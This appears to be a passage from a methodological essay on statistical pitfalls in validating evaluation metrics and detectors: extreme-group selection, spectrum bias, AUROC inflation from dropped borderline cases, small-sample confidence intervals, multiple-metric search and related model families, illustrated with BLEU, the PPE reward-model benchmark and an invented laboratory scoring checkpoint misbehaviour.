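This is largest when the average score in each tail is twice the cut-off, which happens at $p = 0.27$. According to Fowler, the best fraction in each tail is 27 percent when ρ is 0.10 and 23 percent when ρ is 0.8. Fowler's simulations with nine shapes of distribution gave about the same best fraction for every shape except a flat one.

Choosing more extreme groups from a fixed pool leaves fewer people to test, which can make a real relation harder to detect. Fowler gives the example of an employer with 40 rated employees who wants to know whether a new test relates to their ratings, where the true correlation is 0.36. Testing the best and worst 30 percent detects the relation 54 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for testing only the best and worst 10 percent, which is four people in each group.

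The 27 percent rule assumes that the analyst replaces each unit's score with the label "high" or "low", which wastes information. Units near the middle then dilute the comparison because they count as fully high or low. An analyst who keeps the scores and fits a line never gains precision by dropping units. The precision of the slope depends on the number of units times the variance of their scores, so the outer quarters, with half the units and 1.86 times the variance, provide 93 percent of the information in the full set. For a weak correlation, comparing the averages of the top and bottom 27 percent provides about 81 percent of that information, and comparing the units above the median with those below it provides 64 percent.

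So the laboratory could make half as many of its most expensive measurements and lose only 7 percent of its information about the slope. This saves money only if the outcomes have not yet been measured. Collecting outcomes for everybody and then deleting the middle, which Preacher and colleagues call *post hoc subgrouping*, saves no money and lowers power. The 27 percent rule is still used in such settings. *Ego-Tucking* (2026), a study of resilience among Chinese youth, sorted participants into upper and lower 27 percent groups by total questionnaire score, which required collecting everyone's answers first.

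Another problem is that researchers who can move the cut-off after seeing the outcomes have several chances to find a significant result. Fowler describes an early validation of an anxiety scale in which Kendall scored 93 people and compared clinical ratings for the top and bottom 27 percent. The difference was not significant (p = 0.083). The difference between the top and bottom 13 percent was significant (p = 0.001), even though that comparison used less than half as many people. Fowler suggests that the skewed anxiety scores may explain this.

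### Effect sizes from extreme groups

Many extreme-group studies report Cohen's $d$ instead of a correlation. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and readers tend to judge it by a rule of thumb in which 0.5 is a medium effect. But the same $d$ can correspond to relationships of very different strength, depending on how far apart the high and low scorers were to begin with.

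*The Ambiguous Cue Task* (2024) is a psychological study of how people interpret unclear signals. It reported correlations over the full sample and also compared the 10% of participants with the most positive interpretations to the 10% with the most negative. The two groups' well-being differed by a $d$ of 0.48, which was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. If both variables follow bell curves, the groups are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on the metric, so this $d$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 in the whole population. The textbook conversion from $d$ to $r$ would give 0.23 because it does not account for leaving out the middle 80% of participants.

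Preacher and colleagues therefore advise against putting standardized effects from extreme groups into a meta-analysis or comparing them with one another. They say an old formula of Karl Pearson's can convert a correlation from extreme groups back to the full range, but that they had not seen anyone use it in a recent extreme-group study.

### Curvature and noise

Comparing the averages of a high group and a low group can't show whether a relationship is a straight line, because a line can always be drawn through two points. Suppose the laboratory follows up only the outer quarters of its checkpoints, with scores below about 43 and above about 57. On average the low group misbehaves on 8.7 percent of tasks and the high group on 11.3 percent, and a straight line between these averages gives 10 percent for a checkpoint that scores 50. But the averages would be the same if misbehaviour stayed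 at 8.7 percent up to a score of 55 and then jumped to 11.3 percent. Trends within each group could in principle distinguish the two cases, but with a scatter of 1.73 percentage points that would take many checkpoints. The study has no data on the half of checkpoints that score between the two groups. Feldt advised using extreme groups only where there is strong reason to believe the relationship is a straight line, and Preacher and colleagues repeat this advice.

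Preacher and colleagues tested whether middling scores are less reliable than extreme ones, as researchers sometimes claim in defense of this design. They modeled a 15-question test using item response theory, which relates the chance of each answer to the underlying trait. Reliability was 0.81 across the whole population, 0.42 within the middle half, 0.35 within each outer quarter, and 0.88 when the two outer quarters were combined. The increase to 0.88 comes entirely from the distance between the groups, since the test separated people slightly less well within either tail than in the middle. The result depends on questions of medium difficulty, which most tests have. A test made up of very easy and very hard questions could behave differently.

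Extreme scores are also partly due to luck. In another of their simulations, 1,000 people took a test twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of scores. About 76 percent of the people who scored in the top or bottom quarter the first time were in the same quarter the second time. With a correlation of 0.80, which is more typical in psychology, the figure was 69 percent. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) explains that noise in the measure used to form the groups puts some people in the wrong group, which shrinks the groups' differences on every other measure. A laboratory that picks "high-risk" checkpoints from a single noisy run of its warning score should expect some of them to be ordinary checkpoints with an unlucky score.

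### AUROC without the ambiguous cases

Leaving out ambiguous cases can also distort AUROC, because the remaining positives and negatives no longer represent all positives and all negatives. When both samples are representative, the ratio of positives to negatives doesn't affect a detector's expected AUROC, which is the same with equal numbers of each as with one positive in a hundred.

Suppose the laboratory labels a checkpoint positive if its misbehaviour rate is above the median. Take two checkpoints whose rates differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations. With bell curves and a correlation of ρ, the chance that the worse-behaved one has the higher warning score is

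$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.66 for checkpoints one standard deviation apart and 0.92 for checkpoints 3.5 apart. AUROC is the average of this chance over all pairs of a positive and a negative, so it rises when the close pairs disappear.

| Cases left out of the test set | AUROC, ρ = 0.3 | AUROC, ρ = 0.5 |
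|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Middle fifth | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Middle half | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Middle four-fifths | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The detector is the same in every row, but most readers would take an AUROC of 0.92 to mean that it is nearly ready for use and 0.73 to mean that it needs a lot of work.

Dropping ambiguous cases can be reasonable, because transcripts that labellers disagree about have more labelling errors, which lower AUROC unfairly. But labellers may also disagree because the behaviour really is borderline, and a detector in use will meet such transcripts all the time. A team that drops them should at least report how many there were. The omission hardly matters if labellers disagreed about 3 percent of the transcripts, but if they disagreed about half, the table gives an idea of how much of the headline figure may be due to it.

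### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have long known this error as *spectrum bias*. Many studies of diagnostic tests recruit patients known to have a disease and, separately, controls known to be well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". Both groups are easy to classify, which raises the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and specificity (the share of well people who test negative). Doctors, however, use the test on people in between, whose symptoms may or may not come from the disease.

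Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of the effect from 184 studies of diagnostic accuracy. They measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the well. This ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies with separate groups of patients and controls as in studies that tested an ordinary clinical population (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). The result is sometimes quoted as a threefold overestimate of performance, but the corresponding change in sensitivity and specificity is much smaller. A test with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 corresponds to about 87 percent for both. That would still mean about a third fewer errors in the study, an improvement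 that would not appear when the test was used in the clinic.

The size of the bias varies from test to test. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis, found that overall accuracy hardly changed when it left out four studies with obvious control groups. Sensitivity in the remaining five was 0.80 and specificity was 0.99. A threefold bias could easily have gone undetected, though, because the confidence interval for the diagnostic odds ratio in those five studies ran from 69 to 1,130. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* (2016) rated all 57 of its studies with separate cases and controls at high risk of bias in how they chose patients, because this design excludes people who are difficult to diagnose.

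The problem also occurs in medical AI. *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (2021) examined it in Mayo Clinic patients, using an algorithm that detects severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from electrocardiograms. A paper could describe either of the model's two versions as a detector of severe stenosis, but they were trained on different comparisons. One learned to distinguish severe stenosis from anything less severe, while the other learned to distinguish it from no stenosis, so its data included no patients with mild or moderate narrowing.

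The table compares different choices of comparison group for the invented laboratory. The positives are the 10% of checkpoints that misbehave most, and they make up half of the sample in every row except the last. The true correlation is 0.5 throughout.

| Worst-behaved tenth compared with | r | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best-behaved tenth | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Best-behaved half | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| All other checkpoints | 0.56 | 0.77 |
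| All other checkpoints, in natural proportions | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Unequal cut-offs are common where the cases are rare and the controls come from the general population. The second row shows that a broad control group alone does not remove the inflation. In the third row, the sample covers the full range of behaviour and AUROC is correct, but the correlation is still too high because the worst tenth makes up half of the sample. Sampling a wide range of outcomes therefore corrects AUROC when each class is sampled representatively, but it corrects $r$ only when the extreme cases are also no more common than in the target population, or when the analysis weights them down to their true share.

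### When the design is the right one

Comparing extreme groups is still a useful way to find out, with few evaluations, whether a relation exists and whether it is positive or negative. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, thinks the design may be most useful in pilot studies, where researchers look for promising trends in small samples. If a laboratory has twenty candidate warning scores and can run only a few long evaluations, testing each candidate on the checkpoints that score highest and lowest on it is a sensible way to choose which ones to test fully.

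Sometimes no other design is practical. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, note that recruiting cases and controls separately is not recommended beyond the first evaluation of a test. They still felt compelled to do this when evaluating hearing tests at school entry, because so few children have a hearing impairment. Serious misbehaviour by a language model may be rare enough to require the same design.

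Selecting on the metric also doesn't bias the slope if the relation is a straight line, so a laboratory that follows up only the top and bottom tenths of warning scores can still make sound forecasts. Selecting the top and bottom tenths by misbehaviour rate instead would have made the slope about 2.1 times as steep as the true slope. Medical studies that compare known patients with known controls select on the outcome, so the result for selection on the metric does not apply to them.

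Even a sound finding that a relation exists is weak evidence that the metric is useful for judging a single unit. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* (2021) used simulations to make this point about autism research, where researchers often discuss a diagnostic marker after finding a significant difference between diagnosed and undiagnosed people. Moderate to large differences ($d$ between 0.5 and 1.0) were not enough to establish such a marker. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, these differences correspond to AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.76, and many diagnosed people have ordinary scores.

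### Adding the middle back

If outcomes for the middle scorers are already on file, researchers can include them and recompute everything. Otherwise, they can measure a modest random sample of the middle. Suppose the laboratory scored 200 checkpoints and followed up the 20 highest and the 20 lowest. It can draw 20 at random from the remaining 160, measure their misbehaviour, and count each one eight times in the correlation, since each represents eight checkpoints. The weighted correlation will be noisy because 20 checkpoints stand in for 160, but it will no longer be systematically too high. The same 20 checkpoints can also test whether the straight line holds between the two extreme groups. If they misbehave on about 10 percent of tasks on average, and their rates rise with their scores at the expected slope, it probably does.

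Researchers can calculate the weights only if they recorded how many units they passed over. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (2008) points out that when cases and controls come from a source population of unknown size, nobody can work out the probability of disease given the test result, which is the figure a doctor needs most. Likewise, a laboratory that collects striking transcripts of misbehaviour from wherever it can find them cannot work out what share of flagged transcripts would be real cases, however many it collects.

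It is most informative to report a detector's results separately for clear and borderline cases. With ρ = 0.5 and a split at the median, the warning score has an AUROC of 0.84 among the clear cases (the outer quarters of misbehaviour) and 0.60 among the borderline cases (the middle half). For pairs with one clear and one borderline case, the AUROC is 0.74. These mixed pairs make up half of all pairs, and the other two kinds make up a quarter each, so the AUROC over all cases is 0.73. A user who expects mostly borderline cases can see from the separate figures that this detector will do little better than chance.

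The mixed pairs belong in the report because a detector can have the higher AUROC within each band and still have the lower AUROC overall. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty across four question-answering tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method had a higher AUROC than another within every task but a lower AUROC under some mixture of the tasks. The same can happen with clear and borderline cases if the detector that is better within both bands is worse on the mixed pairs. Choosing between two detectors therefore requires the AUROC for each combination of bands and an estimate of how common borderline cases will be in use.

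## Correlations from a handful of models

The range formula gives the correlation a study will find on average, but a single study with few units can find a correlation far from that average. BLEU's correlation, for example, swung between 1 and −1 among the German–English systems. Many machine-learning studies have few units because each unit is a model that someone had to train and evaluate.

### Fisher's transformation

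Errors in a correlation are lopsided. If the true value is 0.9, a sample can miss by 0.4 on the low side but by at most 0.1 on the high side. The statistician Ronald Fisher removed most of this asymmetry by stretching the scale near 1 and −1:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the units are independent and both variables follow bell curves, $z$ is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the true correlation. A 95 percent confidence interval therefore extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of $z$, and the inverse function tanh converts its ends back into correlations:

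$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With five models and $r = 0.9$, $z$ is 1.47 and its standard deviation is 0.71, so the 95% interval on Fisher's scale runs from 0.09 to 2.86. Converted back, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.09, almost no correlation, to 0.99, an almost perfect one.

| Models | Interval for r = 0.9 | Interval for r = 0.5 | Interval for a Spearman's correlation of 0.9 | Smallest r that reaches p = 0.05 |
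|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | −0.68 to 0.96 | −0.17 to 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.28 |

The last column gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that passes the usual $t$ test at the 5% level. A metric with no true correlation would pass one time in twenty. This is a low bar for a metric people want to rely on. With ten models, an $r$ of 0.63 just passes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.90. It takes 31 models to keep the whole interval above 0.8 when $r$ is 0.9, and 70 to keep it above 0.3 when $r$ is 0.5.

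Spearman's correlation has a wider confidence interval than Pearson's. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, by Bonett and Wright, proposes an improved standard error that multiplies the variance on Fisher's scale by $1 + r^2/2$. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) also recommends Fisher's transformation for rank correlations, because intervals computed without it were less accurate when the sample was small and the correlation strong. Five models can be ranked in so few ways that only a perfect ordering gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.9 and raises the p-value to 0.083.

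These intervals are reliable only when their assumptions hold. In *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014), Fisher's interval contained the true value about as often as it should at every sample size in the main simulations. In a separate test of robustness, all the methods produced intervals that contained it less often than they should. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses a data set of 17 points with outliers and a correlation of 0.49. The nominal interval is 0.01 to 0.79, but a *bootstrap*, which resamples the points with replacement and recomputes $r$ each time, gave −0.19 to 0.87.

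A large gap between the two intervals is a useful warning, but the bootstrap itself is unreliable with very few units. With five models, about one resample in ten contains only two distinct models, and two points always have a correlation of 1 or −1. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) tested several bootstrap methods for Spearman's correlation on simulated counts. With ten data points and a true correlation of 0.5 or less, nearly all the intervals were on average more than 1 unit long, which is over half the possible range from −1 to 1. Their coverage approached the nominal 95 percent only with samples of about 50 or more.

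### When a correlation settles down

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated people joining a study one at a time. They drew 100,000 samples from a population with a known correlation, recomputed $r$ at every size from 20 to 1,000, and noted the point after which it stayed within 0.1 of the true value. When the true correlation was 0.2, 80 percent of the samples had settled by 238 people. They advise psychologists to aim for about 250 participants and consider fewer than 150 rarely justified. In one of their own questionnaire studies, a correlation was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274.

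Stronger correlations settle at smaller sample sizes, and a true value of 0.7 needed only 65 people. This result depends on how one defines "settled". The authors meant to use a band of fixed width on Fisher's scale, but readers found that a misplaced parenthesis in the code had given the band a fixed width in $r$ instead. With the band on Fisher's scale, the required sample is about 260 at every strength of correlation. The authors now think the fixed width in $r$, though accidental, was the better choice. Their repository of corrected code, *corEvol*, gives both versions.

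The smaller sample size given for strong correlations applies only when the true correlation is strong, and a high $r$ from ten models is weak evidence of that. The simulations also began at 20 people, so they don't support using any smaller number. However, some decisions don't require knowing a correlation to within 0.1. A laboratory that only wants to know whether a warning score is better than nothing can use far fewer than 250 checkpoints, provided it claims no more than that.

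### BLEU's 0.99 over five systems

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the BLEU metric in 2002 and reported that its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States. The judges rated five translations of each of 50 Chinese sentences, 250 in all, but each correlation rests on only five points, one for each version. The 95% confidence intervals, by Fisher's method, are 0.85 to 1.00 for the first correlation and 0.51 to 1.00 for the second.

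Even the first interval is too generous, because the five "systems" were not a random draw from anything. Three were commercial translation programs and two were human translators, who scored far higher:

| System | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.053 |
| Program 2 | 0.083 |
| Program 3 | 0.093 |
| Human, not a native speaker of either language | 0.193 |
| Human, native English speaker | 0.257 |

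A variable that recorded only whether the translator was human would have a correlation of 0.95 with these BLEU scores. Since the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings, that variable must have had a correlation of at least 0.88 with the ratings. Most of the 0.99 correlation therefore reflects the fact that people translated better than programs in 2002, which was already clear without BLEU. Only three of the data points were programs, and BLEU ranked them in the same order as the judges did, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

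Papineni and colleagues recognized this problem. They wrote that a useful metric must also separate translations of similar quality, and they pointed to BLEU's success with the second and third programs, which were close in quality. They also chose some details of the metric based on the results. Counting word sequences of up to four words gave the best correlation with the English speakers' ratings, although three or five did about as well, and one way of averaging the counts gave a slightly higher correlation than another. These choices probably inflated the 0.99 only a little, but they meant that the same five points were used both to design the metric and to test it.

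The five systems still provided some evidence that BLEU tracks human judgement. BLEU put them all in the judges' order, which a metric that ranked systems at random would do one time in 120. Coughlin (2003), in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality*, later compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations and found that the two agreed closely when the data sets were held constant or were large enough. This larger test supported the claim. But developers spent the next two decades using BLEU to compare competing programs, and the results from the five systems could not establish how closely it tracks human judgement among those.

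### PPE's 0.80 over nine reward models

A more recent case concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's answers so that training can steer it towards the better ones. The real test of a reward model is whether people like the language model trained with it. That test is expensive, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheap benchmark called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). The paper also compared the benchmark's scores with people's preferences for the trained models, a check that most benchmarks never get.

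"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF", which introduced the PPE benchmark, used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with otherwise identical procedures. It then scored the copies using 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The best correlation between a PPE measure and these scores was 0.80, which with only nine models has a 95% Fisher interval of 0.29 to 0.96. The paper's conclusion gives 0.77, for which the interval is 0.22 to 0.95.

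The 0.80 was also the highest correlation found in a search. The PPE paper displays 74 correlations between individual measures of reward models and the final scores. Accuracy at predicting human votes had the highest correlation among the measures based on human preferences. Frick and colleagues then combined each reward model's accuracies on several categories of prompt, such as hard prompts and coding, and varied the rule from taking the worst category to taking the best. The correlation peaked at 0.80 near the worst-category end. They suggest this is because a language model in training will exploit any weak spot in its reward model. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

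For plain accuracy over all prompts, the published scores give a correlation of 0.71, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.93. Much of this correlation comes from two related reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which had the highest accuracies and produced the two best-liked language models. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.28. Nine reward models are too few to tell whether accuracy matters and the Athene models are the clearest example, or whether something else about them made their language models popular.

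The paper's comparisons between measures are even less reliable. Some measures, such as how well a reward model ranks 20 well-known language models, had almost no correlation with the outcome, and the paper concludes that fine-grained measures predict better than aggregate ones. But with only nine reward models, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.66 to 0.66. Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation for RewardBench, an older benchmark. They had picked the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so range restriction could have weakened the correlation enough for chance to make it negative. They did not select models directly on PPE's measures.

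Frick and colleagues say that cost limited them to nine reward models, one base model and one training method. Their result is a reasonable basis for preferring PPE accuracy to a benchmark that hasn't been checked in this way, but it gives very little idea of how large the correlation would be for another nine reward models.

### Many prompts are not many models

PPE contains more than 18,000 prompts, and BLEU's inventors computed its scores on 500 sentences. Numbers like these can make a validation study look much larger than it is. More prompts or sentences make each model's score more precise, but they don't add points to the scatter plot, which has one point per model.

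Suppose the invented laboratory can run 50,000 long tasks and has to decide how to divide them among checkpoints. Suppose also that the true correlation between warning scores and misbehaviour rates is 0.5.

| Checkpoints | Tasks for each | Expected correlation | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

With ten checkpoints, the laboratory measures each misbehaviour rate almost perfectly but still cannot tell a strong relationship from none, because the correlation's sampling error would be 0.25 even with unlimited tasks. A hundred checkpoints reduce the error to a third of that, though noise in the measured rates then lowers the correlation slightly. The laboratory can estimate that noise and correct for it. With a thousand checkpoints, each gets so few tasks that the noise dominates, so spreading the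 tasks as thinly as possible doesn't work either.

The Chatbot Arena votes are an example of the first row. Judging by the published margins of error, noise in the votes accounts for less than a tenth of the variance among the nine scores. Ten times as many votes would have shrunk those margins but left the correlation's interval of 0.29 to 0.96 almost as wide.

More prompts also cannot remove a metric's consistent mistakes about particular models. Wei and Jia separated these mistakes from random error in the WMT data. BLEU disagreed with the human ratings about which system was better in 14.1 percent of pairs. They estimated that 12.7 percentage points of this would remain with unlimited test sentences and noise-free ratings, because BLEU consistently scores some systems too high or too low relative to human ratings. More sentences would only measure that bias more exactly. For ROUGE, a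 comparable metric for summaries, nearly all of the 29.6 percent error was of this kind. Learning how often a metric misranks models requires testing it on more models.

It is a serious mistake to count prompts as units when computing a p-value or an interval. If somebody takes five models with 1,000 transcripts each, correlates the metric with the outcome over all 5,000 transcripts and gets 0.5, the standard formula gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.52. That interval would be right for 5,000 independent models. (Related models cause a milder version of the same problem.)

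### Selection bias from search

Small samples inflate correlations more when researchers report only their best results. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, explained this for brain imaging, where studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. He thought these correlations were inflated mainly because researchers combined small samples with strict significance thresholds. Other psychologists had also considered them inflated, but blamed researchers for using the same data both to choose brain regions and to estimate the correlations.

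His example has 20 subjects and ten brain regions chosen in advance, each with a true correlation of 0.4. Because there are ten tests, the researcher uses a threshold of p < 0.005, and with 20 subjects only correlations above 0.6 are significant. Each region has a 13 percent chance of producing one. In 10,000 simulated tests, the significant correlations averaged 0.69. Even though the researcher did everything properly, any significant correlation would be at least one and a half times the true value.

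Real studies fit this prediction. One with 14 subjects found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and a brain region. A follow-up with 53 subjects found a correlation of −0.28. Yarkoni knew of no brain-imaging study with 50 or more subjects that had reported a correlation of 0.8.

He also warned against reading too much into one result being significant and another not. With 20 subjects and a 5 percent significance threshold, a true correlation of 0.5 is significant 62 percent of the time, and a true correlation of 0.3 only 24 percent. A researcher will therefore often find that one measure "works" and another doesn't, even though their true correlations differ only modestly. The same caution applies to a paper that tests several metrics on ten models and reports that only one metric predicts behaviour.

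In Yarkoni's example the relationship was at least real. A search can also produce an impressive correlation from nothing. Suppose a laboratory has ten models and tries $k$ independent metrics, all useless. If $p(c)$ is the chance that one useless metric reaches a correlation of $c$ in absolute value, the chance that none of them does is

$$\big(1-p(c)\big)^k$$

With $k = 50$, this probability equals one half when $p(c)$ is 0.0138, which for ten models corresponds to a correlation of 0.74. So the best of the 50 useless metrics has an even chance of exceeding that correlation. The chance that at least one of them is "significant" at the 5 percent level is 92 percent.

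| Models | Best of 10 useless metrics | Best of 50 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

(The figures are medians of the largest absolute correlation. A researcher who accepts only positive correlations would get somewhat lower ones, about 0.69 instead of 0.74 for 50 metrics and ten models.)

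A team can test 50 metrics without noticing. An interpretability researcher who trains a probe on each of 25 layers and tries two ways of averaging over tokens already has 50. Choices of prompt, threshold, grader and outcome measure multiply the number, and so does the choice between Pearson's and Spearman's correlation or the decision to drop an outlier. Most of these variants are strongly related to one another, so 50 of them might be only as likely to produce a strong correlation by chance as five or ten independent metrics would be. The table overstates the problem to that extent.

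By the same calculation, the best of 74 independent useless metrics, tested on nine models, would have a median absolute correlation of 0.80, the same as PPE's peak. That peak alone therefore can't show whether the benchmark is good or the search was lucky. This doesn't mean that PPE found nothing, because its 74 measures overlap heavily and accuracy at predicting human preferences is the one most people would have picked beforehand.

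### Checks for a small study

The confidence interval is the easiest check, and every correlation from fewer than about 50 models should come with one. Its main limitation is that Fisher's formula doesn't account for how many metrics were tried. A rough remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by that number. With 50 metrics, the best one must then reach a correlation of 0.99 with five models, 0.87 with ten or 0.68 with 20. This correction is too strict when the metrics are closely related, and it can also reject good metrics. With ten models, a metric with a true correlation of 0.8 would reach 0.87 only about three times in ten.

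A *leave-one-out range* shows how much the result depends on any single model. The researcher drops each model in turn, recomputes $r$ and reports the lowest and highest values. For plain PPE accuracy, the range is 0.55 (without Athene-RM-70B) to 0.82 (without Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B). This is not a confidence interval, which here is more than three times as wide. The range would also have missed the PPE result's main weakness, its dependence on the two Athene models, because dropping either one leaves the other in place. Researchers should therefore also drop whole families of related models. With five models, each recomputed correlation rests on only four points, so even a narrow range is little evidence that the correlation is reliable.

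The best protection against being misled by an honest search is a *permutation test* that repeats the whole search. The laboratory keeps each model's metric scores and shuffles the outcomes among the models, which breaks any real relationship. It then reruns the search, including every metric, layer, threshold and rule for outliers, and records the best correlation. It does this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose best correlation was at least as high as the real one. Because the shuffled searches use the same overlapping metrics as the real search, the laboratory doesn't have to guess how many independent metrics they amount to.

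This test works only if the laboratory kept a record of everything it tried, including the ideas it dropped after a glance at the plot. It also assumes that, if only chance were at work, any model could have had any of the outcomes, which is doubtful when several models share a parent. A low p-value is evidence that some relationship exists, but it does not show that the winning correlation is accurate. With five models, there are only 120 ways to arrange the outcomes. If a laboratory tries 50 independent useless metrics, the chance that at least one puts all five models in exactly the right order or exactly the reverse is 57 percent, so no metric could pass the test after a search like that, however good it was.

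To estimate the size of the correlation, the laboratory has to fix the metric in advance and test it on new models. It also has to fix the prompts, the grader, the layer, the way of combining scores and the outcome, because changing any of them could bring back selection bias. The new correlation is then free of that bias, but it still has the sampling error of a small sample. If the true correlation is 0.5, a test on ten new models will give a significant result only about one time in three, so a failure to replicate would be weak evidence against the correlation. Yarkoni calculated that an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires a sample of 29.

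Few laboratories have 29 spare models, and splitting ten models into five for the search and five for the test would make both halves nearly useless. Searching on all the existing models, publishing the chosen metric with its exact settings, and adding each new model to the test as it appears usually works better. Several laboratories scoring their own models with the same fixed metric could reach 29 much sooner than one laboratory alone. Until then, a metric that shows a high correlation across ten models after a long search is only a promising candidate.

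## Related models and pooled groups

Twenty-nine new models would supply 29 data points only if they were independent. Most collections include related models, such as several sizes of one release, fine-tuned versions of one parent or checkpoints from one training run. Members of such a *family* share training data, architecture and often the later training that shapes behaviour, so a researcher learns less from a second member than from an unrelated model.

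*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In its largest data set, with 349 models, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Models in the same family also share weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, used grammar questions that a panel of models from five developers had answered wrongly. Meta's models scored 0.12 higher on questions picked without Meta's panel model, and the gain remained when that model's own score was excluded.

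### What twelve related models are worth

Suppose the invented laboratory has twelve models in three families of four. Let $c_x$ be the correlation between two members of the same family on the metric, and $c_y$ the same for the outcome. If the metric and the outcome are really unrelated, chance correlations among $n$ models in families of $m$ are about as large as they would be among

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c_x c_y}$$

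independent models. With both family correlations at 0.8, the twelve models are worth about four. An observed correlation of 0.77 would have a 95 percent interval of 0.35 to 0.93 with twelve independent models, but roughly −0.74 to 0.99 with four. The loss depends on the product $c_x c_y$, so family resemblance in the metric alone does no harm.

The formula resembles one that the statistician Leslie Kish gave for averages of clustered samples. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's version to nine language models that judged the same 1,000 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The judges came from seven developers, so choosing models from different developers does not guarantee independence. Kohli counted votes on a question, whereas a validity coefficient $r$ is calculated from points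 on a scatter plot. A mistake that lowers every model's score equally moves all the points together and leaves $r$ unchanged. But models that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest can make the coefficient unreliable.

### Splitting a pooled correlation

A *pooled correlation* uses all the data points and ignores the families they come from. To see what goes into it, split each model's distance from the overall average into two steps: from the overall average to the family's average, and from there to the model. Deviations from a family's average add up to zero within the family, so the two kinds of step don't mix when one multiplies metric by outcome and sums. The covariance is therefore a within-family part plus a between-family part, and dividing by the two overall spreads gives

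$$r = r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2} + r_b\,\eta_x\eta_y$$

- $r_w$ is the *within-group correlation*, the correlation left after subtracting each family's average from its members' values.
- $r_b$ is the correlation between the family averages, with each family weighted by its number of models.
- $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the metric's variance that lies between families, and $\eta_y^2$ is the same share for the outcome.

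Take twelve checkpoints, four from each of three training runs. The runs have average warning scores of 40, 50 and 60 and average misbehaviour rates of 8, 11.1 and 12 percent. Inside each run, scores vary by about 4 points and rates by about 0.8 percentage points, with no relation between the two. Then $r_w$ is 0, $r_b$ is 0.95 and both values of η are about 0.9, so

$$r = 0 \times 0.19 + 0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.77$$

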